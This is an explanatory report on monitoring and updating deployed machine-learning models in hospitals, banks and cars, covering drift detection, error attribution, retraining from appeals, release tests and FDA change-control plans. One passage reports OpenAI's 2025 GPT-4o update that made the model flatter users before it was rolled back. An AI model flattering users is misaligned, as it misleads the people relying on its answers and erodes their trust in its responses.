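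Proposals for an AI investigation body would extend this beyond vehicles. In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled partly on the NTSB, to review plans, monitor systems in use and investigate failures. Arnold and Llerena want governments to have investigative powers because officials often can't know which details they need until after a serious event. They also want agencies to share what they learn, and object to some state laws that restrict this. A permanent body could compare incidents at competing companies, which no company can do alone, and could demand the encrypted model that the outside investigators at OpenAI could not query.

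Such a body would need a secure legal basis. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022 to study major cyberattacks, had no power to compel evidence, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were investigating an attack on telephone companies. The body would also have to choose its cases, because although an aviation authority can investigate every fatal airliner crash, nobody can investigate millions of refused loans and insurance claims one by one. For such decisions, it could investigate a model that many operators share, or a pattern of successful appeals that no operator can explain.

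## Finding out why performance changed after deployment

A model can also get worse gradually, without causing an incident that someone would have to report. A bank may notice that its reviewers overturn more refusals than last year, or a hospital may suspect a problem only because its patients have changed. Both would like to compare the model's outputs with the true outcomes, but a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays in full, and a hospital may never get a confirmed diagnosis for a patient who goes home and doesn't return. They also need the error rates from before release to distinguish a decline from a weakness the model has always had.

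### Three reasons for a rise in errors

A hospital's model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays may start making more errors because the hospital is examining different patients. For example, a new intensive-care unit would produce more images from portable machines at the bedside. Engineers call it covariate shift when the mix of inputs changes but the chance that a given image shows pneumonia stays the same.

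An outcome shift, also called concept drift, is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. For example, after a new virus arrives, shadows on a chest X-ray that used to indicate bacterial pneumonia may have a different cause. Distribution shift is the general term for a change in the cases or in how they relate to outcomes.

The data feed may also be broken. An update to the hospital's software might compress the images more heavily, or a laboratory might start reporting results in another unit. The model then receives different numbers even though the patients and their diseases have not changed.

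These causes can look alike. If the model suddenly reports more pneumonia, the disease may have become more common (prevalence shift), or a new scanner may be producing brighter images (covariate shift). *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) argues that operators need to know the cause of a change as well as detect it, and presents a method that sorts detected changes in images into prevalence shift, covariate shift and a mixture of the two.

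The feed is worth checking first because the check doesn't require outcome data. The hospital can run a few hundred stored raw images through its current preprocessing and compare the results with the processed values it saved at the time. This won't reveal a fault that arose before the raw images were stored, such as a badly adjusted scanner, so the hospital should also compare brightness and missing values machine by machine.

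### Splitting a fall in accuracy

Suppose that 80 per cent of the hospital's images are type A, from fixed machines, and the model gets 95 per cent of them right. The other 20 per cent are type B, from portable machines, and it gets 70 per cent of those right. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90 per cent. A year later, type B makes up 40 per cent of the images and accuracy on type B has fallen to 65 per cent, so overall accuracy is 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 65 = 83 per cent.

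The hospital can explain the seven lost points by changing one thing at a time. With the new mix and the old accuracies, overall accuracy would be 85 per cent, so the change in mix accounts for five points. The worse performance on type B accounts for the other two.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, write this split as a formula. Let Z₀ and Z₁ be the error rates on each type of case before and after the change, and let E₀ and E₁ be averages over the old and new mix. Then

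E₁[Z₁] − E₀[Z₀] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

where the first term on the right is the covariate shift and the second is the outcome shift.

The two losses need different remedies. The model still reads type B images as well as it did before they became more common, so the hospital could send those images to a radiologist or train the model on more of them, including old ones. If the relation between images and disease has changed, however, old images would teach the model the outdated relation, so the hospital needs recent images with confirmed diagnoses.

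Before acting, the hospital should check whether the differences could be due to chance. If the later figures come from 400 images, the 95 per cent Wilson interval for overall accuracy is 79 to 86 per cent, so the overall fall is probably real. But only 160 of those images are type B, and the interval for accuracy on them is 57 to 72 per cent. That range includes the earlier figure of 70 per cent, so the fall on type B could be due to chance. The hospital would need about 350 type B images to estimate accuracy on them to within five percentage points.

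### Monitoring before and after the outcomes arrive

Monitoring usually starts with the inputs, because they are available at once. The software compares a recent batch with a reference batch from a period when the model worked well. One common measure, the population stability index (PSI), sorts each input into bins and calculates

PSI = Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of reference and recent cases in bin i. Operators often set the alarm at 0.2. In the X-ray example, the change from 80/20 to 60/40 gives 0.196, so a change that cost five points of accuracy would not raise an alarm.

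The next step is to compare the outputs, such as the share of images that the model labels as pneumonia. This ignores input changes that don't affect the model's outputs, but it also misses any error that leaves the overall pattern of outputs unchanged.

Once the true outcomes are known, the operator can count errors directly. According to *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, counting errors suits scheduled audits better than real-time monitoring because it requires labelled outcomes. The operator should group cases by prediction date and wait until most outcomes in a group are known. For example, a bank learns of early defaults long before it can confirm that other customers have repaid, so a recent group of loans will look worse than it is. A hospital can shorten the wait by having radiologists label a random sample of images every month.

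In the meantime, the operator can estimate accuracy from the model's own confidence. If the model is 95 per cent confident about each type A image and 70 per cent confident about each type B image, the new mix gives an estimate of 85 per cent. *FMMO* (Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan, 2026) explains that this works only if the model's probabilities are well calibrated and the sample is large enough. The estimate includes the loss from the new mix but not the two points lost to worse performance on type B, because the model is as confident about those images as before. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) notes that estimates made without outcomes depend on assumptions, such as that only the mix of cases has changed.

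| Signal | When available | Five points lost from the mix | Two points lost on type B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input statistics | At once | Visible if the alarm is sensitive enough | Not visible |
| Output statistics | At once | Visible if outputs differ between types | Not visible |
| Accuracy estimated from confidence | At once | Visible | Not visible |
| True outcomes | Weeks to years later | Visible | Visible, given enough type B cases |

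The last step is to set the alarm thresholds. If software tests 14 independent inputs every day at the usual 5 per cent level, chance alone will cause an alarm on about half the days. A Bonferroni correction reduces this to about one day in 20 but makes real changes harder to detect.

*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data in which nothing had changed. With 50 cases a day, the population stability index (PSI) raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 200 cases a day, it did so on fewer than two days on average, and with 300 or more, it raised none. Small batches cause false alarms because a bin that should contain five of 50 cases will often contain three or seven by chance. Singh also reports that a Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms from other tests, but the paper's detailed tables give the same number with and without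 the correction, so that finding needs checking.

For error rates, the operator can add up small excesses over time with a cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − e₀ − k)

Here eₜ is the error rate in week t, e₀ is the normal rate and k is a small allowance for chance variation. Suppose the normal rate is 10 per cent, the allowance is 1 point and the alarm goes off when the sum exceeds 5 points. Weekly rates of 10, 12, 13 and 14 per cent give sums of 0, 1, 3 and 6. The alarm therefore goes off in the fourth week, even though no single week is far from normal.

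*KAISEN* (2026) tested a CUSUM monitor on clinical risk models in 48 runs, each with an artificial drift. At its reference threshold, the monitor detected 40 of the 48 drifts, after an average of about 3,000 patients, and raised 27 false alarms. All the false alarms came from one of three random versions of the data, while seven of the eight missed drifts came from another. A suitable threshold therefore depends on the data, which suggests that operators should tune thresholds on their own past data.

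The choice of error measure also affects which changes are detected. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, the AUROC of a model that predicts emergency admissions stayed between 0.844 and 0.887 over six simulated years, while some other measures worsened. AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients. If every predicted probability became 5 percentage points too high, AUROC would not change, but a hospital using the predictions to plan beds would reserve five too many beds for every 100 arrivals.

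### Missed harm and needless alarms on chest X-rays

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group before and after COVID-19 arrived. Their monitor, which combined the images with the model's outputs, detected the first wave after a delay. The model's AUROC for the 14 findings it was trained to recognise hardly changed.

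The alarm was still useful, because a model that wasn't trained to recognise a new disease can remain good at recognising the old ones, and its AUROC for those doesn't measure how well it handles patients with the new one. Kore and colleagues recommend re-evaluating the model after such an alarm, especially where confirmed diagnoses are slow or expensive to obtain.

Their monitor needed a lot of data. When they artificially increased the share of male patients, samples of 500 images never produced a significant result. With 4,000 images, the monitor detected the change only once the increase reached 40 per cent. A small clinic might need months to collect that many images. Sensitivity also varied between groups for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. The monitor detected a 5 per cent increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but didn't detect an increase in those over 65 until it reached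 30 per cent.

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether alarms indicate harm. They altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as adding blur or changing the brightness, and ran them through two existing models. One monitor checked the model's internal representation, the list of numbers the model calculates from an image before its final layer. The other checked the model's outputs. The first raised an alarm in 97 per cent of the tests and the second in 52 per cent.

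The researchers then changed the internal representation only in directions that did not affect the final layer's output, so the outputs stayed the same to more than twelve decimal places. The representation monitor raised an alarm in all six of these tests, and the output monitor raised none. The alarms were correct, in that the representation had changed, but the change could not have affected any patient's result.

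The representation monitor also missed changes that made predictions worse. In a further experiment with two other models, Badea and colleagues shifted the outputs directly. Four of these shifts worsened the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. The output monitor detected all four, and the representation monitor detected none.

Neither monitor was best at predicting every kind of harm. The change in the average predicted probability gave the best estimate of how much the Brier score worsened, but for losses of AUROC it did worse than guessing the average loss. The representation monitor did best for AUROC. These rankings may not hold in a hospital, because the image changes were artificial and the first two models fell short of the researchers' own minimum standard. The distinction between an alarm and a harm doesn't depend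 on the rankings, and it held for all four models.

### Attributing the drop to particular changes

When outcomes are available from both before and after a drop in performance, software can look for the variables responsible. Singh and colleagues developed a method called SHIFT that first tests whether any sizeable subgroup has lost more accuracy than the operator will tolerate. It runs this test separately for covariate and outcome shifts. If it finds such a subgroup, it tests which variables could explain the loss. SHIFT doesn't need a diagram of what causes what.

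Researchers tried SHIFT on a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital unexpectedly. The model's accuracy fell by 6.1 per cent when they moved it from an academic hospital to one serving a different population. It fell by 15.4 per cent in one subgroup, which contained about 42 per cent of the new patients. The leading explanation for both kinds of shift was the number of earlier emergency visits. This can mean that the variable's definition has changed, and the researchers found that the two hospitals had extracted it from their records differently. Once they corrected this, the covariate shift no longer caused a significant loss in any subgroup. Without the test, the new hospital might have retrained the model instead of correcting the data.

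SHIFT lists a variable as a possible explanation if the data don't rule it out. With little data, it can rule out fewer variables, so the list may include some that had nothing to do with the drop. Someone has to check each one, as the researchers did here.

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses Shapley values to divide the whole drop among its causes. The X-ray example attributed five points to the new mix and two to the lower accuracy on type B because it changed the mix first. If the accuracy changes first, while only 20 per cent of images are type B, the lower accuracy accounts for one point and the new mix for six. Shapley values average the two orders, which attributes 5.5 points to the mix and 1.5 to the lower accuracy.

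Their method uses Shapley values to divide the credit for the performance change among causal mechanisms, each of which describes how one variable depends on its direct causes. To estimate what would happen if only some mechanisms changed, the software reweights the old cases. In the X-ray example, it would give each old type A image a weight of 0.75 and each old type B image a weight of 2, which turns the 80/20 mix into 60/40.

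The method relies on strong assumptions. The operator must know which variables cause which and must have measured all of them, and the mechanisms must be able to change independently. The old data must include every kind of case found in the new data, because the software can't reweight missing cases. Zhang and colleagues show that the explanation for a drop in performance depends on the causal diagram. If a disease causes a symptom and becomes more common, the method attributes the drop to the disease, but if the symptom leads to the disease and becomes more common, the method attributes it to the symptom. The drop can be the same size in both cases, and the operator usually can't tell from the data alone which diagram is right.

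One test of the method used a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on data from hospitals in the American Midwest and applied to hospitals in the South. Removing some older patients from the Midwestern data created a known difference in age. The method attributed 29.5 per cent of the rise in the Brier score to age, and training on additional older patients then cut the drop in performance by 36.6 per cent. The test confirms that the method can find a deliberately introduced cause, but the true causes of the other 70 per cent are unknown. Both this case and the readmission case compare different hospitals, so they are only indirect evidence of how well these methods explain a decline at one hospital over time.

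*Why did the distribution change?* (2021) presents an earlier method, which explains changes in the data rather than changes in performance. This can mislead an operator, because a large change in a variable the model doesn't use may not affect its errors.

### Changes in explanations as an early signal

Some monitoring tools also track feature attributions to check whether the ranking of inputs has changed. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021), which describes Amazon's own product, says such a change can be an early sign of declining accuracy and can be detected without true outcomes. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proposes a finer test, which trains a second model to distinguish old attributions from new ones. If the second model succeeds, the monitored model is using its inputs differently.

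Some evidence supports using attributions for this. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* cites work on artificial data in which attributions were a better signal than the inputs. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* applied Shapley values to emergency admissions during COVID-19, where they could show which patient characteristics had become more important to the model's predictions. This would help staff who already knew that something had changed to work out what it was.

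But software calculates attributions from the model and its inputs, without using outcomes, so the attributions stay the same if only the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. No test based on attributions could detect the two points lost on type B images.

Attributions can also fail to reveal changes in the inputs. Zafar and colleagues trained models on five datasets and then added noise to the test data. On an artificial dataset, one model's AUROC fell from about 0.95 to 0.85, but its five most important features and their order stayed the same. On the COMPAS data about reoffending, strong noise in age and race raised the false-positive rate from 37.8 to 70.4 per cent for a protected group and from 10.2 to 36.2 per cent for the privileged group. Age was not among the top five features with or without the noise, so an auditor who looked only at that list would not have noticed the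 problem.

Zafar and colleagues compared only ranked lists, and a test on the full set of attributions might have detected more. They recommend combining several signals and raising an alarm if any changes. Their combined monitor raised an alarm in all 22 of their experiments, including one in which the AUROC did not change. They acknowledge that they did not test how often it would raise an alarm when nothing had changed. An operator can use attributions to investigate an alarm from another source, but stable attributions are not evidence that a model still works.

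### When using the model changes or hides the outcomes

Even true outcomes can give a misleading picture of a model's performance, because people act on its output. Suppose a model warns that 100 patients will deteriorate, and 50 of them would do so without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 30 deteriorations. The hospital's records show 20 correct warnings and 80 false ones. If doctors grow to trust the model and treat patients sooner, the share of correct warnings will fall further, and a monitor may report a decline in performance even though the model hasn't changed.

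The hospital can't solve this by counting only untreated patients, because the model rated most of them as low-risk. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) shows that valid monitoring is still possible if the hospital compares patients with similar characteristics and one of two conditions holds. Either the choice of whom to treat among similar patients must be unrelated to how they would have fared, or any bias in that choice must stay constant over time. A hospital can make the first condition more plausible by recording everything that influenced the decision to treat. The second could easily fail if staff come to trust the model more over time.

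The opposite error, trusting a harmful model because its predictions come true, is more dangerous. If doctors withhold treatment from patients who a model predicts will die, those patients are more likely to die, and the model looks accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can stay accurate after deployment and still do harm, and that a decline in a model's ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients may even be a sign that it is helping them. An operator who watches only accuracy could therefore keep a harmful model or withdraw a useful one.

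*Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu, 2020) concludes that one can infer little about a model's benefit from standard measures without either data on the intervention's effects or strong assumptions. A hospital could obtain such data by hiding the score for a small random share of patients, who would receive normal care, and comparing their outcomes with everyone else's. This would need ethical approval and would be hard to justify for a warning already known to save lives. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) adds that monitoring can have aims other than tracking average performance. A hospital may care more about limiting how many patients a faulty model affects, and so prefer an early signal to a more precise one.

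A bank can also misread its default rate, because it never sees whether refused applicants would have repaid. Suppose it makes 1,000 loans and 80 borrowers default. The next year it gets 1,000 similar applicants but refuses the riskiest 250, of whom 40 would have defaulted. The default rate among its borrowers falls from 8 to 5.3 per cent, which looks like an improvement in the model. But the figures leave out the 210 refused applicants who would have repaid.

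Lenders can try to fill the gap with reject inference, which assigns probable outcomes to refused applicants. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) does this by repeatedly labelling some of them and retraining the model, and reports better results than earlier versions of the technique on real credit data. But the labels are guesses based on accepted applicants, so they won't reflect a change in which refused applicants become more likely to repay and accepted ones do not. The bank can get real outcomes by lending to a random sample of the applicants the model would refuse, but it has to do this every month, because a single sample can't show a change.

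## Updating the model from contested cases, incidents and new data

Once an operator knows why a model makes errors, someone has to decide whether retraining is the right fix and how to put the new model into service. Software can adjust the model automatically after each case or batch of cases, or developers can freeze the model, collect data for some months, then retrain it, test it and release it as a new version.

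### Continuous learning and periodic releases

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) uses the term "continuous learning" only for changes that software makes automatically, not for those that require human action or review. US device rules allow for both kinds of change, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that most authorised AI devices use fixed algorithms.

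The main reason is testing. If a stroke detector adjusts itself every night, Monday's test results may not apply to Friday's model. A bank could store a year of daily versions of a 500 MB credit model in under 200 GB, but nobody could examine all 365 for new errors. Continuous learning also lets anyone who supplies data change the model. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users, within a day of its launch because users had taught it to post abuse.

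Regulation also discourages continuous learning in medical devices. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that US reviewers assess a device at one point in time and expect it to stay largely unchanged. In the EU an update may require a new assessment, and *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the cost often leads manufacturers to sell a static model, which can't adapt when patients or clinical practice change. Continuous learning makes more sense for a spam filter, where users correct errors within hours and each error does little harm.

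Developers of automated cars generally collect recordings from the fleet, retrain the model centrally and send out a new version. If each car learned by itself, the cars' models would soon differ, and investigators could no longer compare failures across the fleet.

Developers of large language models also usually train on new data and feedback between releases. But a product can change while its model stays the same. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists prompts, retrieval strategies, guardrails and user interfaces among the parts that may change. An agent that saves notes for later use can also change its behavior without retraining. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) observes that regulators designed approval for products that do not change, unlike such an agent. An operator should therefore give every change to a prompt or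 document collection a version number and test it as a release.

### Which contested cases to learn from

A successful challenge doesn't always reveal a fault in the model. When the applicant whose file contained a namesake's defaults was reassessed on corrected data, the model gave a risk of 0.45 and would have approved her. If developers added her original file to the training data with the label "should have been approved", they would teach the model that two recent defaults matter less than they do. The error that needs fixing is in how credit records are matched to applicants.

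Developers of a lending model should sort overturned decisions by cause before they retrain it. If the data were wrong, they should have them corrected at the source. If a reviewer relied on a fact the model never received, such as a new employment contract, they can consider adding an input. Only cases in which the model had the right data and still produced the wrong decision are candidates for retraining. Even then, the label is a reviewer's opinion until the applicant repays or defaults.

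Overturned refusals are also a biased sample. People appeal refusals but never approvals, so a model trained only on successful appeals would learn to approve more people. The bank has to add approved loans to the training data, including those that ended in default.

An update that uses contested cases also has to correct for who appealed. In the earlier example, the bank reviewed 200 appealed refusals and re-checked a random 400 of the other 9,800. It found 120 errors in the first group and 20 in the second. That is 23 per cent of the 600 cases, although the estimate for all refusals was 6.1 per cent. The usual remedy is to weight each case by the inverse of its chance of selection. Each appealed refusal counts once, and each re-checked one counts 9,800/400 = 24.5 times. The weighted total is 120 + 20 × 24.5 = 610 errors in 10,000 refusals, or 6.1 per cent.

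Weighting makes the result more sensitive to individual cases, because one mistaken label among the re-checks counts as 24.5 mistakes. A common measure of the resulting loss of precision is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each case's weight. Here, the 600 weighted cases give about as much precision as 416 cases drawn evenly.

After an accident, developers have too few cases, rather than many biased ones. They can take the recording of one crash and vary the speed, light and angle in simulation. If they train on every variation, they have nothing left to test with, so they should hold back some that differ in kind, such as a person pushing a pram instead of a bicycle. They also need randomly chosen clips of ordinary driving, because a model trained on thousands of near-identical crashes may start braking for bicycles leaning against a wall. Uber had delayed emergency braking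 because it worried about such false alarms.

### Finding the training examples behind an error

When the model itself is at fault, developers can look for the training examples responsible. The direct method is to remove an example, retrain and see whether the error disappears, but that takes one training run per example. Koh and Liang's *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) estimates the result without retraining. For a training example z and a misjudged case t, the change in the loss on t if developers removed z is approximately

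(1/n) ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The loss L measures how wrong the model is on a case, and n is the number of training examples. The gradient ∇L shows how the loss changes with each of the model's weights, and H describes the curvature of the average loss over the training data. A negative result means removing z would make the model less wrong about t.

Koh and Liang tested this on a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not, so that three of the remaining four had returned, and the model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test data. The cause was not clear from the model's coefficients, because 14 of the 127 inputs had a larger coefficient than the input for being a child. Calculating how much each training patient influenced the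 prediction for one of these test children identified the cause, because the four training children each had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patient.

The approximation works well for simple models like that one. Basu, Pope and Feizi found in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021) that the estimates are often inaccurate for deep networks. Developers can still use the estimates to shortlist examples, then check them by removing the top few hundred together and retraining. They should look at the examples before deleting any. In the hospital case, deleting the records of the three children who had returned would have hidden the problem, and the remedy was more data on children.

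### Marking a reason as wrong

A reviewer can sometimes tell that a model relied on an input it should have ignored, such as a patient's age when diagnosing pneumonia, whether or not its output was correct. In explanatory interactive learning, the software shows a person an output and its explanation, the person marks the inputs that should not have mattered, and developers retrain the model with a penalty for using them.

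Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed the best-known penalty in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017). Leaving out a standard term that keeps the weights small, their loss is

L = −Σₙ log pₙ + λ Σₙ Σ_d ( Aₙd × ∂/∂xₙd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )²

The first part is the ordinary training loss, where pₙ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer for example n. The second part is a penalty, where ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives to answer k, and the derivative measures how much the outputs respond to a small change in input d. The mask Aₙd is 1 where a person marked the input as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere, so only marked inputs add to the penalty. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty.

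*Interpretations Are Useful* (Rieger and colleagues, 2020) compared this penalty with others on handwritten digits. In one dataset, each image had a grey corner patch whose shade corresponded to the digit during training but was random in the test. A network trained without the penalty got 60.1 per cent of the test images right, and one trained with it got 99.0 per cent. In a second dataset, each digit had its own colour during training, and the test reversed the colours. Networks scored 0.2 per cent with or without the penalty. A mask can cover a corner patch but can't separate a digit's colour from its shape, because both occupy the same pixels. Rieger and colleagues' own penalty raised the score on this test to only 31.0 per cent.

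The penalty can also fail because it relies on gradients. As in the example of the capped pedestrian score, an output can depend heavily on an input whose gradient is zero, so a network can satisfy the penalty and still use the marked input. Teso and Kersting's *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) avoids gradients by adding copies of the case to the training data, with the same label but random values for the marked input. This suits credit models built from decision trees, which have no useful gradients.

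Results on new data are mixed. In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2021), Viviano and colleagues trained networks on medical and other images to ignore everything outside regions that experts had marked. The networks did better on data that differed from the training data. But the networks whose heat maps moved furthest into the marked regions did not reliably improve the most, so a better heat map is poor evidence that the model has been corrected. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li and colleagues, 2023) found that when images contain several misleading cues, suppressing one often makes networks rely more on another. The test images showed cars against city or country backgrounds, with a nearby object as a second cue.

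These were prepared datasets with known cues, which are easier to handle than a hospital's records. A hospital that has penalised a model's use of age should change the age in test cases and rerun the new version on them, then measure its errors on patients from a hospital that supplied no training data. It should also check inputs that correlate with age, such as bone density on an X-ray, because the model can use them in place of age.

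### The release check

Suppose the bank has retrained its credit model. It runs the old and new versions on the same 20,000 past cases with known outcomes, none of which it used to train either version.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 18,700 | 300 | 19,000 |
| Old model wrong | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Total | 19,200 | 800 | 20,000 |

The error rate falls from 5 to 4 per cent. McNemar's test checks whether this could be chance, using only the cases that one version got right and the other got wrong:

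(500 − 300)² / (500 + 300) = 50

If the versions were equally accurate, this figure would exceed 3.84 only one time in 20, so the improvement is almost certainly real. The 95 per cent interval for the improvement is about 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points.

However, 300 people whom the old model judged correctly now get a wrong answer. The average sets them off against the 500 corrections, although they are different people. To learn who they are, the bank counts corrections and new errors separately in each slice. It might find this:

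| | Cases | Old errors | Corrected | New errors | Errors after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recently self-employed | 500 | 65 (13%) | 10 | 60 | 115 (23%) |
| Everyone else | 19,500 | 935 (4.8%) | 490 | 240 | 685 (3.5%) |

The self-employed make up 2.5 per cent of cases but a fifth of the new errors. Their error rate rises by ten percentage points, which adds only a quarter of a point to the average.

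The bank should run McNemar's test in every slice, with a correction for the number of slices. With 40 slices, the Bonferroni cut-off is 0.00125. If the new model fixes none of the old model's errors in a slice, it must make at least eleven new ones before the exact test gives a significant result. A small slice can therefore get much worse without a significant result. For slices where errors do serious harm, the bank should instead use a non-inferiority test. It sets in advance the largest worsening it would accept and releases the model only if the confidence interval excludes anything larger.

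Someone should also read the 300 cases. At ten minutes each, that takes 50 hours, a small effort for a model that will be used on thousands of applications. The reader can separate the good customers the new model rejects from the bad risks it approves, and may notice that some cases share a feature not covered by any of the slices.

Some of the 300 new errors may not be caused by the new data. Because of predictive multiplicity, repeating the old training on the old data with a different random seed also changes individual results. If that alone produces 250 new errors, the bank should look first at the instability of its training. Averaging several models reduces such changes, as does training the new model to match the old one's outputs where the old one was right.

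New errors also do more harm than old ones if people have learned where to trust the model. Bansal and colleagues (2019, *Updates in Human-AI Teams*) showed in experiments that an update can make a model more accurate but the people who work with it less accurate, because the new errors fall where people had stopped checking.

When developers continue training a neural network on new cases only, it may lose accuracy on older kinds, a common source of new errors called forgetting. If a hospital retrains its X-ray model only on images from portable machines, for example, the model could become less accurate on images from fixed ones. Mixing old cases into the new training data usually helps. The hospital should also keep a permanent test collection with an example of every fault it has corrected, and keep those examples out of the training data so that the model can't memorise them.

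### An update to a lung-disease model

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a release check of Fibresolve, which helps doctors to recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, from CT scans. The second version also uses age, sex and lung capacity. Both versions classified the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease, and gave the same result for 96.7 per cent of them. The new version detected 44.6 per cent of the patients with the disease, up from 41.0 per cent, and correctly ruled it out in 88.0 per cent of the others, up from 86.6 per cent.

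These percentages imply that the update corrected eight diagnoses and introduced two errors. The paper reports p = 1.00 from a McNemar test, which matches a comparison of how often each version reported the disease (63 times each). Comparing how often each version was right gives a p-value of about 0.11, and neither result establishes an improvement.

The plan required the new version to meet the same overall targets as the original for detecting the disease and clearing other patients, and to be no more than ten percentage points worse on either measure. The new version stayed within that margin, but the margin is wide for a model that detects 41 per cent of cases, because a new version could detect almost a quarter fewer cases than the original and still be within it. Both versions detected only 11.8 per cent of cases among patients with well-preserved lung capacity, so the update did not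 improve detection in the group in which the disease is hardest to see. IMVARIA, the manufacturer, employs some of the researchers.

The check also reused the patients whose data had supported the first version's authorisation. If a manufacturer tests many versions on the same patients and picks the best, that version will look better than it is. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that FDA guidance calls for sequestered test data, which developers cannot see. Even sequestered data become a less reliable test if a manufacturer repeatedly uses scores on them to choose between versions.

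### Trial running, staged release and rollback

Future cases may not resemble past ones, so the operator can run the new version alongside the old one on every live case, showing staff only the old version's output. In the example, the versions disagree on 800 of 20,000 cases, or 4 per cent. At that rate, a bank with 10,000 applications a month would have about 400 disagreements to examine. If the output is simply "accept" or "refuse", the bank needs outcomes only for those 400 cases to compare the versions, because in all the others both versions are right or both are wrong.

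A silent trial can't show how staff will react to the new output, or how traffic will respond to a car that brakes earlier. To find out, the operator has to release the version to a small share of users first. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-argument templates for the UK's defence science laboratory, recommend such phased releases for autonomous systems. They point out that several versions may then operate at once, so the operator must also check that they interact safely. They add that not updating may be more dangerous than updating if the old version has a critical flaw.

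A rollback puts the old version of a model back into service. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users, and began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Users who rate responses are as unrepresentative as people who appeal decisions. The update had done well in standard tests and a trial with a small group of users, but some expert testers had felt that the model seemed slightly off. OpenAI gave the overall results more weight than the testers' warning.

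Rollback works only if the operator has kept the old preprocessing code, settings and data formats together with the old model. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed framework for hospital software, includes a registry with change logs and rollback handles. The operator should decide in advance which error rate triggers a rollback and who may order it. Restoring the old version also restores its errors, so if those are dangerous, staff need a way to work without either version. Fibresolve instead uses its first version as a fallback for patients without a lung-capacity measurement, who were 29 of the 300 patients.

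### Changes that regulators accept in advance

A medical-device manufacturer in the US normally needs new authorisation for a significant change. Since a 2022 law, it can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. FDA recommends three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each one, with pass marks fixed in advance;
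- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks.

If a change is in the plan and the manufacturer follows the protocol, it can release the new version without asking the FDA again. Releasing a version that failed to meet the pass marks is a deviation from the plan, and the FDA may seek seizure of the device or an injunction. The device's labelling should mention the plan, and the manufacturer should tell users about changes, for example in a version history.

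*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) explains that a plan may cover retraining, new kinds of scanner and sometimes an additional group of patients, but not a new intended use or changes that introduce new risks. An approved plan therefore does not give general permission for a model to learn on its own, as *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* also stresses.

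The FDA finalised its guidance in December 2024. RAPS (2024), an association of regulatory professionals, reports that the final version added a section on version control. The current text is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August 2025. Few manufacturers have used the option. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 per cent, had a plan. Public documents described all the recommended elements for only 72 per cent of those 43. The researchers who did the count suspect there are barriers but could not identify them. Some manufacturers may also have no significant changes planned.

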